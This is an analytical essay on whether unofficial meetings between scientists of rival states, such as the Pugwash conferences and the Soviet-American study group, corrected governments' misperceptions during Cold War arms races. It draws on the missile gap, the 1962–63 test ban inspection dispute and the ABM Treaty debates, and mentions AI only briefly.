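# Unofficial contacts between scientists of rival states: their effect on misperception in arms races, and their prospects for AI

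## How arms races feed on misjudgement, and what scientists' unofficial contacts are meant to do

In unofficial scientific contacts, researchers from rival states meet to discuss weapons and security without negotiating for their governments. The best-known series, the Pugwash conferences, began in 1957 and brought together Soviet and American scientists. National academies of sciences later held less public talks, and American and Chinese AI experts now hold similar meetings.

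Organisers hope that unofficial meetings between scientists of rival states make arms races less dangerous, mainly by correcting governments' mistakes about one another. It is far from clear that the meetings ever changed what a government believed or did, or that they could do so for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Whether they can help depends largely on what kind of mistake drives an arms race.

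### The security dilemma

A government can end up in an arms race it never wanted. The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traced this to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to protect itself "decrease the security of others". A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy that large could also raid a neighbour's coast or cut off its colonies. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that Germany built its navy against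 Britain, but he thought the British often overlooked something the Germans recognised, which was that Britain could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel.

Jervis compared arms races to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who all stay at their posts share a stag, but if one of them chases a rabbit, the others go hungry. Similarly, each state likes mutual disarmament best, then being the only one armed, then both arming, and finally being the only one disarmed.

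Jervis only ranks those outcomes, but suppose for illustration that they score 4, 3, 2 and 1. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back yields 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and arming yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is the better choice once *p* passes one half. If being caught disarmed would mean ruin, and so scores −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. Two states that both want peace will then still arm unless each is nearly certain that the other will hold back, which fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited does most to drive the dilemma.

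In a race of this kind, a conversation that truthfully raises *p* can change the outcome. It does nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a harsher game in which each state would most like to be the only one armed. If that game is played only once, each state is better off arming whatever its rival does. Jervis noted that repeated play makes cooperation possible again, because each state can then respond to what the other has done.

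Planners sometimes fail to consider the peaceful option. Jervis found a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would follow if Britain built them, if Russia did, or if both did, but not what would follow if neither did.

### Fear or aggression

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis drew another distinction that matters for judging talks between rivals. In the spiral model, fear drives the arms race. Each side mostly wants to be safe, but reads the other's defensive steps as hostile and responds to them. Threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. In the deterrence model, the rival is aggressive and the danger comes from its belief that the defenders are weak or irresolute, so reassurance invites attack.

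A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare points out that both models explain war by misperception, since in each a state adopts a policy wrongly expecting the other side to comply. But the misperceptions are opposite, and the remedy for one often makes the other worse, so an official who misjudges the rival can do real harm with a policy that looks sensible.

If the spiral model fits, a few well-informed scientists who can explain to each government what the other fears may help a great deal. If the deterrence model fits, an aggressor would want to send friendly scientists to offer reassurance. Even then, contacts might be useful, because each side also needs to understand the other's threats. Jervis's *Deterrence and Perception* (1982) adds that deterrence can fail when the two sides hold different beliefs about how much harm a threat involves or how likely it is to be carried out.

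Some spirals do not rest on a mistake. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* treats the security dilemma, in which states that seek only security can still fuel competition between them, as the rational foundation of the spiral model. In *Three Types of Spirals*, Stephen Van Evera complained that Jervis never spelled out the elements of a spiral, and separated three kinds with different causes and solutions. In the kind that stems from the security dilemma, a state knows what it is doing when it arms. If both governments already see the situation accurately, talking has no error to correct, and the situation itself has to change.

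### The missile gap

The standard example of an arms race fed by a wrong belief is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, Americans were convinced that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one country to the other. The Soviet Union announced a successful ICBM test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies then had to guess how many missiles the Soviet Union would build.

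In a first forecast that December, the CIA (1957) expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype ICBMs at some point between mid-1958 and mid-1959. Eight months later, the agencies jointly judged in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (CIA, 1958) that it could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or, at the latest, 1962. They conceded in a footnote that they had picked these numbers arbitrarily to measure what Soviet industry could manage. They also had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce or deploy the missiles.

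In February 1960 the US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961 and 350 to 450 by mid-1963, according to the US State Department's published text of *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). In August they could no longer agree on one forecast. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, also published by the State Department, gives three, which reach 200, 400 and 700 launchers by mid-1963. At that point the agencies had not positively identified any operational launching site away from the test range.

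In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate sharply. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), published by the US State Department, put the existing Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers able to fire at the United States. By that count, the February 1960 forecast for that summer had been about six to twenty times too high. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. Even the agreed figure may have been too high. In a later estimate, also published by the State Department, analysts concluded that the first-generation Soviet ICBM had been deployed at only four launchers, all at one complex.

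By 1961 the missile gap favoured the United States, and probably had since 1959, according to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Joan and John Bird that the CIA published with the documents. It attributes the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead to Soviet secrecy, thin evidence, biased analysis, Soviet boasting, and the real success of the Soviet tests. Alarm over those tests and Sputnik led to new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic attack programmes at once. *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, a CIA talking paper from 1968, argued that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it, since the Soviet surge of 1957 had also impressed legislators and the public. That is plausible, but the agency had an interest in limiting its share of the blame.

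Without photographs of launch sites, analysts estimated Soviet missile numbers partly from what they thought Soviet leaders wanted. In February 1960 most of the agencies thought Moscow wanted a substantial deterrent and the ability to strike first if it saw an attack coming. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought it wanted "decisive military superiority", and so forecast 640 missiles on launchers by mid-1963, while his colleagues forecast 350 to 450. That August the Army's intelligence chief complained that the others were setting aside negative evidence and would overestimate as a result. Budgets also had some influence. As Bird and Bird observe, the largest numbers came from the service most likely to gain from a large threat.

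The Soviet government also wanted the Americans to make this error. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev was communicating all the time, so a failure to communicate does not explain this misperception.

### Four errors a channel might correct

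The missile gap was an error about *capabilities*, and scientists at a conference are badly placed to correct such errors. The true number is usually secret, anyone who knows it commits a crime by revealing it, and the listener has good reason to suspect that the information was planted. In this case an insider, Colonel Oleg Penkovskiy of the Soviet military, did disclose information, but he did so as a spy.

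Unofficial contacts seem more likely to correct errors about *intentions*. A visiting physicist can describe what worries people at home, and a listener who has known the physicist for years has some basis for judging whether to trust the description. But the physicist may not know what the leaders plan, and Jervis pointed out that even an honest answer goes out of date, because leaders change their minds and new ones come to power.

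The error might instead be about *what a weapon would do*, such as whether a missile defence would work and how the other side would respond to it. Much of the answer is physics and engineering, which are the same in both countries, so the listener can check the argument without trusting the speaker or learning a secret. This seems to be the kind of error that scientists are best equipped to correct.

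Finally, governments can be wrong about whether an agreement could be verified, meaning whether measurement or inspection could confirm that a rival is doing what it says. The missile gap shows why this is hard. As Bird and Bird put it, American analysts eventually had to prove a negative, that no large missile force existed in a vast and closed country. In September 1961 the agencies judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. This was enough for them to cut their estimate, but the Air Force still dissented. If scientists can show that some method of checking works, a state can expect to discover a violation in good time. Being cheated would then do it less harm, so it can take more of a chance on its rival. Jervis's argument implies that reducing this harm can matter as much as trust.

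### Track two talks, and why anyone would believe them

Diplomats call talks between governments track one. Track two talks are policy discussions between people from rival states who hold no official position, and track 1.5 talks also include officials. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy*, a study of such unofficial talks in the Middle East and South Asia, describes them as policy discussions whose ideas may influence official policy over time. The Clingendael Institute's *Rethinking Track Two Diplomacy* divides the work into socialising the elites who take part, filtering ideas so that participants adopt other people's thinking as their own, and transmitting the results into policy. A dialogue can do the first two very well without changing a government's policy.

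Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on experts and international policy, used the idea of an epistemic community to explain why governments listen to scientists. An epistemic community is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Leaders facing a technical problem they do not understand turn to these experts and may adopt the experts' view of the problem, including where their own country's interest lies. If experts in two rival states belong to the same community, both governments may arrive at compatible policies. Emanuel Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied this idea to nuclear weapons. He argued that an American epistemic community played a key role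 in spreading the idea of arms control, even though it was really several factions with some common ground.

Haas wrote that leaders look to such a community for descriptions of how physical or social processes work and what an action is likely to lead to. He explicitly excluded guesses about other people's intentions. His account therefore suggests that scientists could help correct errors about what a weapon would do and about verification, but it gives much less reason to give special weight to a physicist's opinion of the Kremlin or the White House.

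Haas also accepted that the distribution of power between states strongly limits how far governments follow their experts. One contributor to his issue found that the experts' agreement could be put into practice only in areas removed from day-to-day politics, which does not describe nuclear weapons well. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Mai'a Cross (2013) complained that most research on epistemic communities was limited to groups of scientists and to single cases. A single case can show how experts might influence governments, but it gives little evidence of how often they do.

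Klaus Gottstein's *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* (2003) makes a simpler argument, about scientists' character, drawing on his time as science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington. He wrote that diplomats expect instructions and treat their own opinions as secondary, while scientists learn to form their own view of the merits, to drop it when the facts go against it, and to expect other researchers to catch a false result when they try to repeat it. In his example from the early 1970s, West Germany decided to buy some of its reactor fuel from the Soviet Union, and American officials wondered whether the country was drifting out of the Western camp. They accepted reassurance that the purchase was purely commercial, and Gottstein thinks an argument from facts and analysis played an important part in persuading them. The reassurance corrected an error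 about intentions, but the two countries were allies and Gottstein was there as an official.

The argument weakens when the subject is a rival's secret programme. Scientists fear exposure because others can repeat their experiments, which is impossible for measurements made inside a closed weapons laboratory. The independence that Gottstein values comes from tenure and from not needing re-election, whereas Soviet citizens who dealt with foreigners risked the attention of the secret police. Gottstein admits that scientists often know too little about political life, and that some politicians regard them as "eggheads".

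Some organisers keep everything private so that participants can speak candidly. The US National Academy of Sciences set up its Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) in 1980 to advise on such questions and talk with foreign scientists. According to Gottstein, its working rule is no agreements, no joint declarations and no publicity. As a result, there is little public record of the talks.

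### The chain from a meeting to a decision

An unofficial contact affects policy only if scientists meet, someone learns something true, that person reaches a decision-maker, and the decision changes as a result. If a meeting takes place and each of the other three steps happens half the time, independently, only one meeting in eight changes a decision. These odds are invented, but they may help explain why organisers can run good meetings for years without affecting policy.

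Attendance lists and letters can establish whether scientists met, but this is the weakest evidence that their contacts had any effect. It helps to know whether the participants knew anything about the secret subject and whether they kept coming back.

Showing that someone learned something true requires a record of what they believed before and after, preferably written at the time, and independent confirmation from archives or inspections that the new belief was correct. A change of mind is not enough, because people can also adopt false beliefs, as the CIA analysts of June 1959 did from Soviet statements.

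The best evidence that a scientist had access to a decision-maker is a memo, an entry in an appointments diary, or a seat on a body that advised the leadership. Closed governments release few such papers, so a missing memo is weaker evidence against access in Moscow than in Washington. The argument over influence also matters most for closed governments. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, concluded from Russian archives and interviews that outside contacts at times played a crucial role in Soviet policy because they supplied information and ideas to a closed society. Many other observers think the influence was negligible.

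Showing that the talks changed a government's decision requires evidence of its earlier position and of the other pressures on it at the time. A document in which the decision-maker gives the scientists' argument as a reason would be close to ideal. Participants' memoirs are much weaker evidence, since few people remember their own efforts as pointless. It is always hard to know what would have happened without the talks.

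Penkovskiy's report shows how hard that last link can be to make. He was better placed than almost any conference delegate, and in the spring of 1961 he told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few operational ICBMs. He was right, and his report reached the people who wrote the estimates. Yet in June the agencies issued another estimate that they had to cut sharply in September, after satellites had photographed enough of the country to show that many suspected missile sites were not missile sites.

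## Pugwash, the test ban and crisis messages, 1957–1967

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was much more powerful than expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters, and one of the crew died. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), the accident broke the secrecy around the new weapon, and scientists began to dispute official claims that fallout posed little danger. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein and nine others also signed. It warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and it called on scientists to meet.

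Russell wanted the meeting to look neutral, which was difficult because he had worked on the manifesto with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, acting president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers. The federation was Communist-led and opposed American nuclear weapons but not Soviet ones, and two of the London organisers were also senior figures in it. Russell insisted on keeping it out of the conference. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel magnate, provided the money. Spencer (2007) recounts in *Pugwash and the Bomb* that four days after the manifesto appeared, Eaton wrote to Russell and offered to pay for a meeting at his seaside home in Pugwash, Nova Scotia.

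Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met at Pugwash in July 1957, including Americans, Russians, Britons, Chinese and Japanese. They agreed to try to influence governments, to keep a channel open between scientists, and to educate the public. A small committee chose whom to invite to later conferences. Participants attended as individuals and spoke in private, but the organisers published a statement of findings after each meeting. CISAC, the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, later ruled out such joint statements.

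Eaton paid for the first, second and fifth conferences. The organisers then broke with him because many Americans saw his anti-war activities as pro-Soviet. In the 1960s the host country's national academy of sciences usually paid for the conferences.

### Delegates under watch

Soviet scientists attended Pugwash meetings as individuals only in name. Spencer, a long-standing member of the Canadian Pugwash group, writes that the Soviet government stopped some invited scientists from travelling. An "interpreter" always accompanied those who did come, openly monitored them and sometimes changed what they said. The physicist Peter Kapitza, who had lost his post after criticising Stalin's police chief, attended one meeting in the first decade. Andrei Sakharov, who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and became a dissident, could not attend until after his release from internal exile in 1986.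 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash from London, remembered both men as unusually bold in speaking their minds, which suggests that the state was keeping away some of the people most likely to say something it had not approved.

American critics concluded that the meetings spread Soviet propaganda, and the Senate's internal security subcommittee published a staff analysis arguing this in 1961. Some later writers went further, describing scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Historians who have worked in the archives support only part of the charge. Kraft and colleagues consider it well documented that the Soviet bloc tried to influence Western debates about peace, but think it far from clear that these attempts affected policy. They also warn that many relevant government papers remain classified.

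Surveillance made Soviet delegates poor guides to what the Kremlin intended. Less obviously, Soviet control also made them a good way to get messages to Moscow, because they had to report home. Probably the strongest evidence that a Pugwash meeting affected a government is a letter Khrushchev wrote three weeks after the London conference of September 1962.

### Telling bombs from earthquakes

That conference dealt with a problem that had held up a ban on nuclear tests since 1958. Each government could detect explosions in the air, in space or under water with its own instruments. But an underground test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, and distant seismographs could not always tell the two apart. American negotiators therefore wanted on-site inspections, in which an international team would visit the place where a suspicious tremor began. In an oral history published by ADST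 (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, one participant says the United States would not accept any plan without inspections. Khrushchev thought inspectors would be spies. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," he protested, according to Time's *A Bang in Asia*.

By 1960 the two sides were arguing about how many inspections a test ban should require. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three a year that August, against an American proposal of 20, and withdrew its offer in November 1961. Time reported that the Western plan at the start of 1962 still required at least 12 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and 19 control posts there with international staff.

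Arthur Dean, the chief American delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks, later explained that the United States based its numbers on one inspection for every five tremors that instruments could not identify. Soviet scientists said their country had no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would mean 12 inspections. American scientists thought there were many more, and if there were 100 or more, Washington would have asked for 20 inspections.

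A simple calculation shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose that ten of 60 unidentified tremors are secret tests and that inspectors choose which to visit at random. Their chance of visiting at least one test site is about 43 per cent with three inspections, 79 per cent with eight and 91 per cent with twelve. With only one secret test, the chances fall to 5, 13 and 20 per cent. Real inspectors would do better because they would visit the most suspicious sites first. Still, a few inspections could make a long series of secret tests risky without doing much to catch an isolated test.

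Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, had a similar view. In *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow's transcript of a White House recording, he says he could always get away with cheating on one or two explosions, but doubts that the Soviet Union could hide a large series.

### The sealed stations

The scientists in London proposed to reduce the need for inspectors by placing instruments closer to the earthquakes. The host government would install automatic seismic stations, sealed against tampering, and periodically return the instruments to an international commission, which would analyse the records. Wiesner explained that if the outside network picked up a tremor it could not identify, the commission might ask for the records of the unmanned stations nearby. These would usually show that it was an earthquake, but a few cases would always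 remain in doubt, so he still wanted some compulsory inspections.

This was the kind of technical question that suits scientists from rival states, and the proposal soon reached Khrushchev. On 28 September Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, credited the idea to two British scientists at the Pugwash conference, Edward Bullard and William Penney, and said that his government could accept it. He added that prominent American scientists and the Soviet participants had approved it too. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement," he wrote, giving this as a reason to move ahead. He still thought that existing instruments were good enough, however, and was offering the stations to satisfy American doubts. He did not say that the scientists had changed his mind about the science.

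Khrushchev's letter also changed the proposal by offering two or three stations on the territory of each nuclear power. The next day Kennedy asked Wiesner what the scientists had really said, without telling him that the question was prompted by a letter from Khrushchev. Wiesner had their statement and replied that it gave no number, only "enough". He said that two or three stations would make no difference. He guessed at first that the system would need hundreds, and later that perhaps 50 would do.

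Khrushchev was also wrong about who had agreed. By December he described the stations as a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He wrote that the Americans who signed the statement had not discussed it with responsible officials and that none of them was a seismologist. A leaflet from British Pugwash gives a third version, in which American and Russian scientists developed the idea. The published statement made it easier to assume that prominent Americans had signed only with their government's approval. That assumption may have seemed natural in Moscow, where the state decided who could attend Pugwash meetings.

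Even so, the idea entered the official negotiations. In his October *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions worth developing but asked for many more stations and a modest number of inspections. In January 1963 the delegations exchanged lists of sites and measurements of background noise, according to the *Editorial Note* on the talks by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. Kennedy had objected that the three sites Khrushchev proposed lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, and Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union chose places near Los Alamos, Hanford and Savannah River for its own "black boxes" in the United States. All three were centres of American nuclear weapons work, so the request is unlikely to have calmed fears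 that monitoring was a cover for spying.

### How Khrushchev came to expect three inspections

On 19 December 1962, after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three on-site inspections a year. He believed that Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the United States might settle for two to four. Kennedy answered on 28 December that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten.

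Two American accounts describe what Dean said. One is a statement William Foster, head of the US disarmament agency, made in Geneva on 1 March 1963 (*Disto 1129 from Geneva*, published by the Office of the Historian). Foster said that on 30 October Dean told Kuznetsov the United States had in mind "a small number" of inspections, without giving a figure. On 7 November Dean specified eight to ten. After that meeting a Soviet diplomat named Timerbaev checked the number with Alexander Akalovsky, the American who had accompanied Dean, and repeated it correctly.

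In his own account, a letter of 23 February, Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied ever suggesting three inspections. He wrote that Kuznetsov had asked in October about two or three. Dean had replied "emphatically no", but added that the Soviet side would find the Americans reasonable if it accepted the principle. On 7 November, by his account, Kuznetsov read out a memorandum from Khrushchev that allowed at most two or three, and reminded Dean of his earlier mention of a small number. Dean then explained that by "small" he meant nearer to eight or ten.

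These accounts conflict on an important point, because Foster said that Kuznetsov was still refusing all inspections on 7 November. Dean was writing from memory more than three months later. But he also recalled that the Soviet text was too hedged for him to tell whether it gave inspectors a clear right to visit a site, so the two Americans may have interpreted the same vague offer differently. They agree that Dean said eight to ten inspections in November, and that the Soviet side had earlier heard him mention a small number. Because both had an interest in clearing the American side, a Soviet note of the October meeting would be a better test.

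The error most likely came from the word "small". Moscow had itself offered three inspections in 1960, so a Soviet diplomat who heard the word from the chief American negotiator could easily have assumed he meant about that many. This does not explain why Khrushchev still believed the mistaken figure six weeks after Timerbaev had checked the real one. His diplomats may have taken eight to ten for an opening bid, or he may have found the lower number useful with his colleagues.

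There is some evidence that Khrushchev was sincere. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and peace campaigner who carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev, reported that a Soviet contact named Zhukov had insisted Khrushchev was convinced that three inspections and three stations would fully meet American requirements (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*). When Cousins visited Khrushchev in April 1963, he found him angry and suspicious (Arms Control Association, *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*).

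### What Wiesner said

Some histories partly blame Wiesner. According to them, he told a Soviet scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, in the autumn of 1962 that Moscow should revive its old offer of a few inspections so that the two sides could negotiate a compromise. But Kennedy's letter and Foster's statement both deal with a Soviet complaint about Dean, and neither mentions Wiesner.

A better-documented conversation took place on 15 August 1962, when Wiesner, Dean and another American official spoke privately with Kuznetsov in Dean's hotel room. The Americans explained why inspections were essential and said they were not trying to eliminate every risk. They reported in the Office of the Historian's *Disto 727 from Geneva, August 16* that they now felt sure there was "no misunderstanding of position in either direction", but their confidence did not last long.

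Wiesner's later remarks make the Fedorov story plausible but don't prove it. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jerome Wiesner*, he said that the exact number of inspections had not really mattered and that most of the Americans involved never expected to carry one out. He said inspections were mainly meant to keep domestic opponents of a ban from claiming that the Russians were testing undetected, and that five would have been a good compromise. Someone who thought this could well have urged a Soviet colleague to open with an offer of three.

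In the same interview he recalled an informal contact that had given Washington a correct impression. Early in the administration, Kennedy suggested that he find out what the Russians he knew were thinking, and he came back convinced that they did not intend to make a deal on a test ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. He was speaking 25 years later, but his account suggests that such contacts could sometimes reveal a rival's intentions.

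Informal talk probably did create the mistake about inspections, but it was talk between officials. Dean was negotiating for his government, and Wiesner advised the president. A similar error arose in the same weeks with no scientist involved. On 18 September 1962 the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. The president thought his brother had mentioned a pause of perhaps six months in underground tests. Ten days later Khrushchev wrote as if Washington had accepted the idea in principle, and proposed five years. In both cases a person with authority spoke imprecisely in private, and the other government heard something close to what it already wanted.

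### Whether the mistake cost a wider treaty

The mistake did some damage, because Khrushchev thought he had met the American demand and then saw Kennedy ask for more. In January 1963 his envoy Nikolai Fedorenko complained that Washington was undervaluing a major concession, which was to accept any inspections at all. He also argued that the old American figure had no foundation, since Washington had just halved it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*.

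But Kennedy had corrected the number within nine days of Khrushchev's letter, and the disagreement remained. The Harvard Crimson reported that by March the United States was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was still offering three. Wiesner blamed domestic politics. He said senators had threatened to reject a treaty, and Khrushchev later told an American reporter that he had not dared to go back to the Politburo for more. Khrushchev's remark is second-hand, but it fits his refusal to offer more than three.

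The treaty faced other obstacles besides the number of inspections. In February 1963 Wiesner, in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, called the number the principal issue but warned that the United States had no clear position on many other questions about how the treaty would operate. Even if the two sides had compromised on five inspections, they would still have had to settle these questions. The misunderstanding probably made Khrushchev less willing to bargain, but it is hard to believe that it alone prevented a complete ban.

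In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, so the treaty did not need inspections or sealed stations.

The British Pugwash leaflet, which misdates the signing of this treaty to October, says that the 1962 discussion of the stations influenced it. The link is weak, since the governments reached agreement by setting aside the problem that the stations were meant to solve. Khrushchev had written in September 1962 that the two sides no longer differed over how to check a ban on the other three kinds of test. The meetings may have had the much smaller effect of helping to keep the subject under discussion. Spencer is convinced that quiet conversations at Pugwash influenced history, but says she knows of no independent proof that they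 influenced most of the treaties its members list. Her exception is the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

The treaty also did little to slow the arms race. According to The New York Review of Books, total testing rose afterwards as weapons designers learned to do underground almost everything they had once done in the air. Wiesner remembered that Kennedy was sad they had achieved something important for public health without stopping the development of weapons. The idea of placing instruments on a rival's territory returned in 1986, when foreign scientists set up a seismic station near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk.

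### Messages during the Cuban crisis and the Vietnam War

Pugwash's supporters also credit it with carrying messages in emergencies. The British leaflet says that links between American and Russian Pugwash scientists gave the two governments an unofficial channel during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. It names no scientist and describes no message, so the claim is hard to check. Kennedy and Khrushchev had already been writing to each other secretly in the weeks before the crisis, so any channel through scientists would have been an addition to direct contact. It is quite possible that scientists passed messages, but that would not mean anyone with power acted on them.

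According to the leaflet, a 1967 Pugwash meeting, which Henry Kissinger attended, prepared the way for a secret channel to the North Vietnamese leader, Ho Chi Minh, through French members of Pugwash. The channel, code-named PENNSYLVANIA, had the support of President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The leaflet quotes McNamara's later judgement that it laid the foundation for the start of the Paris negotiations between North Vietnam and the United States.

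McNamara is a credible witness that the channel existed, because he was in a position to know. He is a less independent witness to its importance, because he had supported the initiative and later joined Pugwash. The leaflet's broader claim, that Pugwash played a part in ending the war, is harder to defend. Formal talks opened in Paris in May 1968, and the fighting went on until 1975. Only records from Hanoi could show whether the messages changed what North Vietnam's leaders were willing to accept. Scientific expertise had little to do with the channel, which relied on Pugwash acquaintances who could reach Ho when American officials could not.

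## Soviet and American scientists on missile defence, 1964–1972

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the best evidence that Pugwash ever changed what a government did. ABMs are interceptors meant to destroy incoming nuclear missiles, and the treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from using them to defend their whole territory. It was surprising that the Soviet government signed, because it had started putting interceptors around Moscow a decade earlier, when the Americans had deployed none. In the usual account, American scientists persuaded Soviet scientists that missile defences endangered both sides, and the Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders.

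### How a defence can invite attack

The American scientists argued that missile defence could undermine strategic stability, even though an interceptor can only destroy missiles that someone else has fired. Strategic stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons.

Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 140. A country that fires first gets 860 through. If it waits and loses 80 per cent of its force to a first strike, it has 200 left and gets only 60 through.

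A defence that can stop 140 warheads removes 14 per cent of an all-out attack of 1,000, but 70 per cent of a retaliatory strike of 200. A government that struck first would then have to absorb 60 warheads, instead of 200 without the defence. Sixty would still be a catastrophe, but a government convinced that war was about to start might prefer it to the 860 that would get through if its rival struck first. Its rival can do the same sum, so in a crisis both have a reason to fire early, if only for fear of being second.

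The obvious reply to a rival's defence is to build more warheads. Without that defence, a country that wants 200 warheads to get through after losing 80 per cent of its force needs 1,000. If the defence can stop 140, the country needs another 700, so that 340 survive and 200 get through. A defensive weapon thus sets off Jervis's spiral, because the country may only want its old deterrent back, but its rival sees a force that could land 1,560 warheads in a surprise attack and will probably respond.

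These sums assume that the defence always stops the same number of warheads and that a first strike always destroys four fifths of its target. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a country that keeps many of its missiles on them would lose a smaller share and have less need to fire early. No one could know in advance how many warheads a defence would stop, and that uncertainty tends to make the arms race worse, because cautious planners assume that the enemy's defence will work and their own won't.

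The Soviet Union built 64 interceptors to defend Moscow, and the American response was far out of proportion. To overwhelm them, the United States developed missiles with several warheads each and added thousands of warheads, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* (2025). It later emerged that the system's designers had prepared for only six or seven incoming missiles. Some American officials already thought it weak. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) quotes Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff, who wrote in May 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably defeat it. The Strategic Air Command still planned massive nuclear strikes on the sites.

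### The argument reaches Pugwash

American scientists presented the case against missile defences around cities at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled that he, Jack Ruina and Carl Kaysen gave a paper on the dangers of putting anti-ballistic missiles there, and showed it to the Soviet delegation first as a courtesy. Ruina knew the subject from running the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and Kaysen from serving in the White House as deputy to the national security adviser, a post he had just left.

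Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash scientists, was a mechanical engineer and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He and his colleagues opposed the American proposal to ban missile defences.

A large annual conference was a poor place for that argument. *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) concluded that the scientists needed smaller and more effective meetings to affect policy. The idea of a Soviet-American study group had come up at the Moscow Pugwash conference of 1960, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, became its leading figure on the American side. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide *RG XXI-B*, the Ford Foundation funded the group from 1963 and Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy. Its members called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The American committee behind it shared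 the initials CISAC with a later, separate committee at the National Academy of Sciences.

The group first met in June 1964, for two weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The talks were off the record, and anti-missile systems were among the main subjects. A second meeting followed in Moscow in the spring of 1965, but the third came only in December 1967. According to the guide, Soviet scientists by then found it easier to attend Pugwash, which became the natural place for such talks. Doty nevertheless regretted how little close contact there had been. The group met again in October 1969 and September 1970, for a total of only five Soviet-American sessions before the treaty, though its members also saw each other at Pugwash conferences and on private visits.

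Most accounts date the Soviet scientists' change of mind to 1964. According to von Hippel's article *Arms Control Physics* (1989), Lev Artsimovich, head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Millionshchikov both heard the American case that year and later helped to persuade their government. The testimony about Millionshchikov is more specific. Two American scientists found him deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, and they attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Evangelista relies on their recollections, although other sources differ about what Millionshchikov thought.

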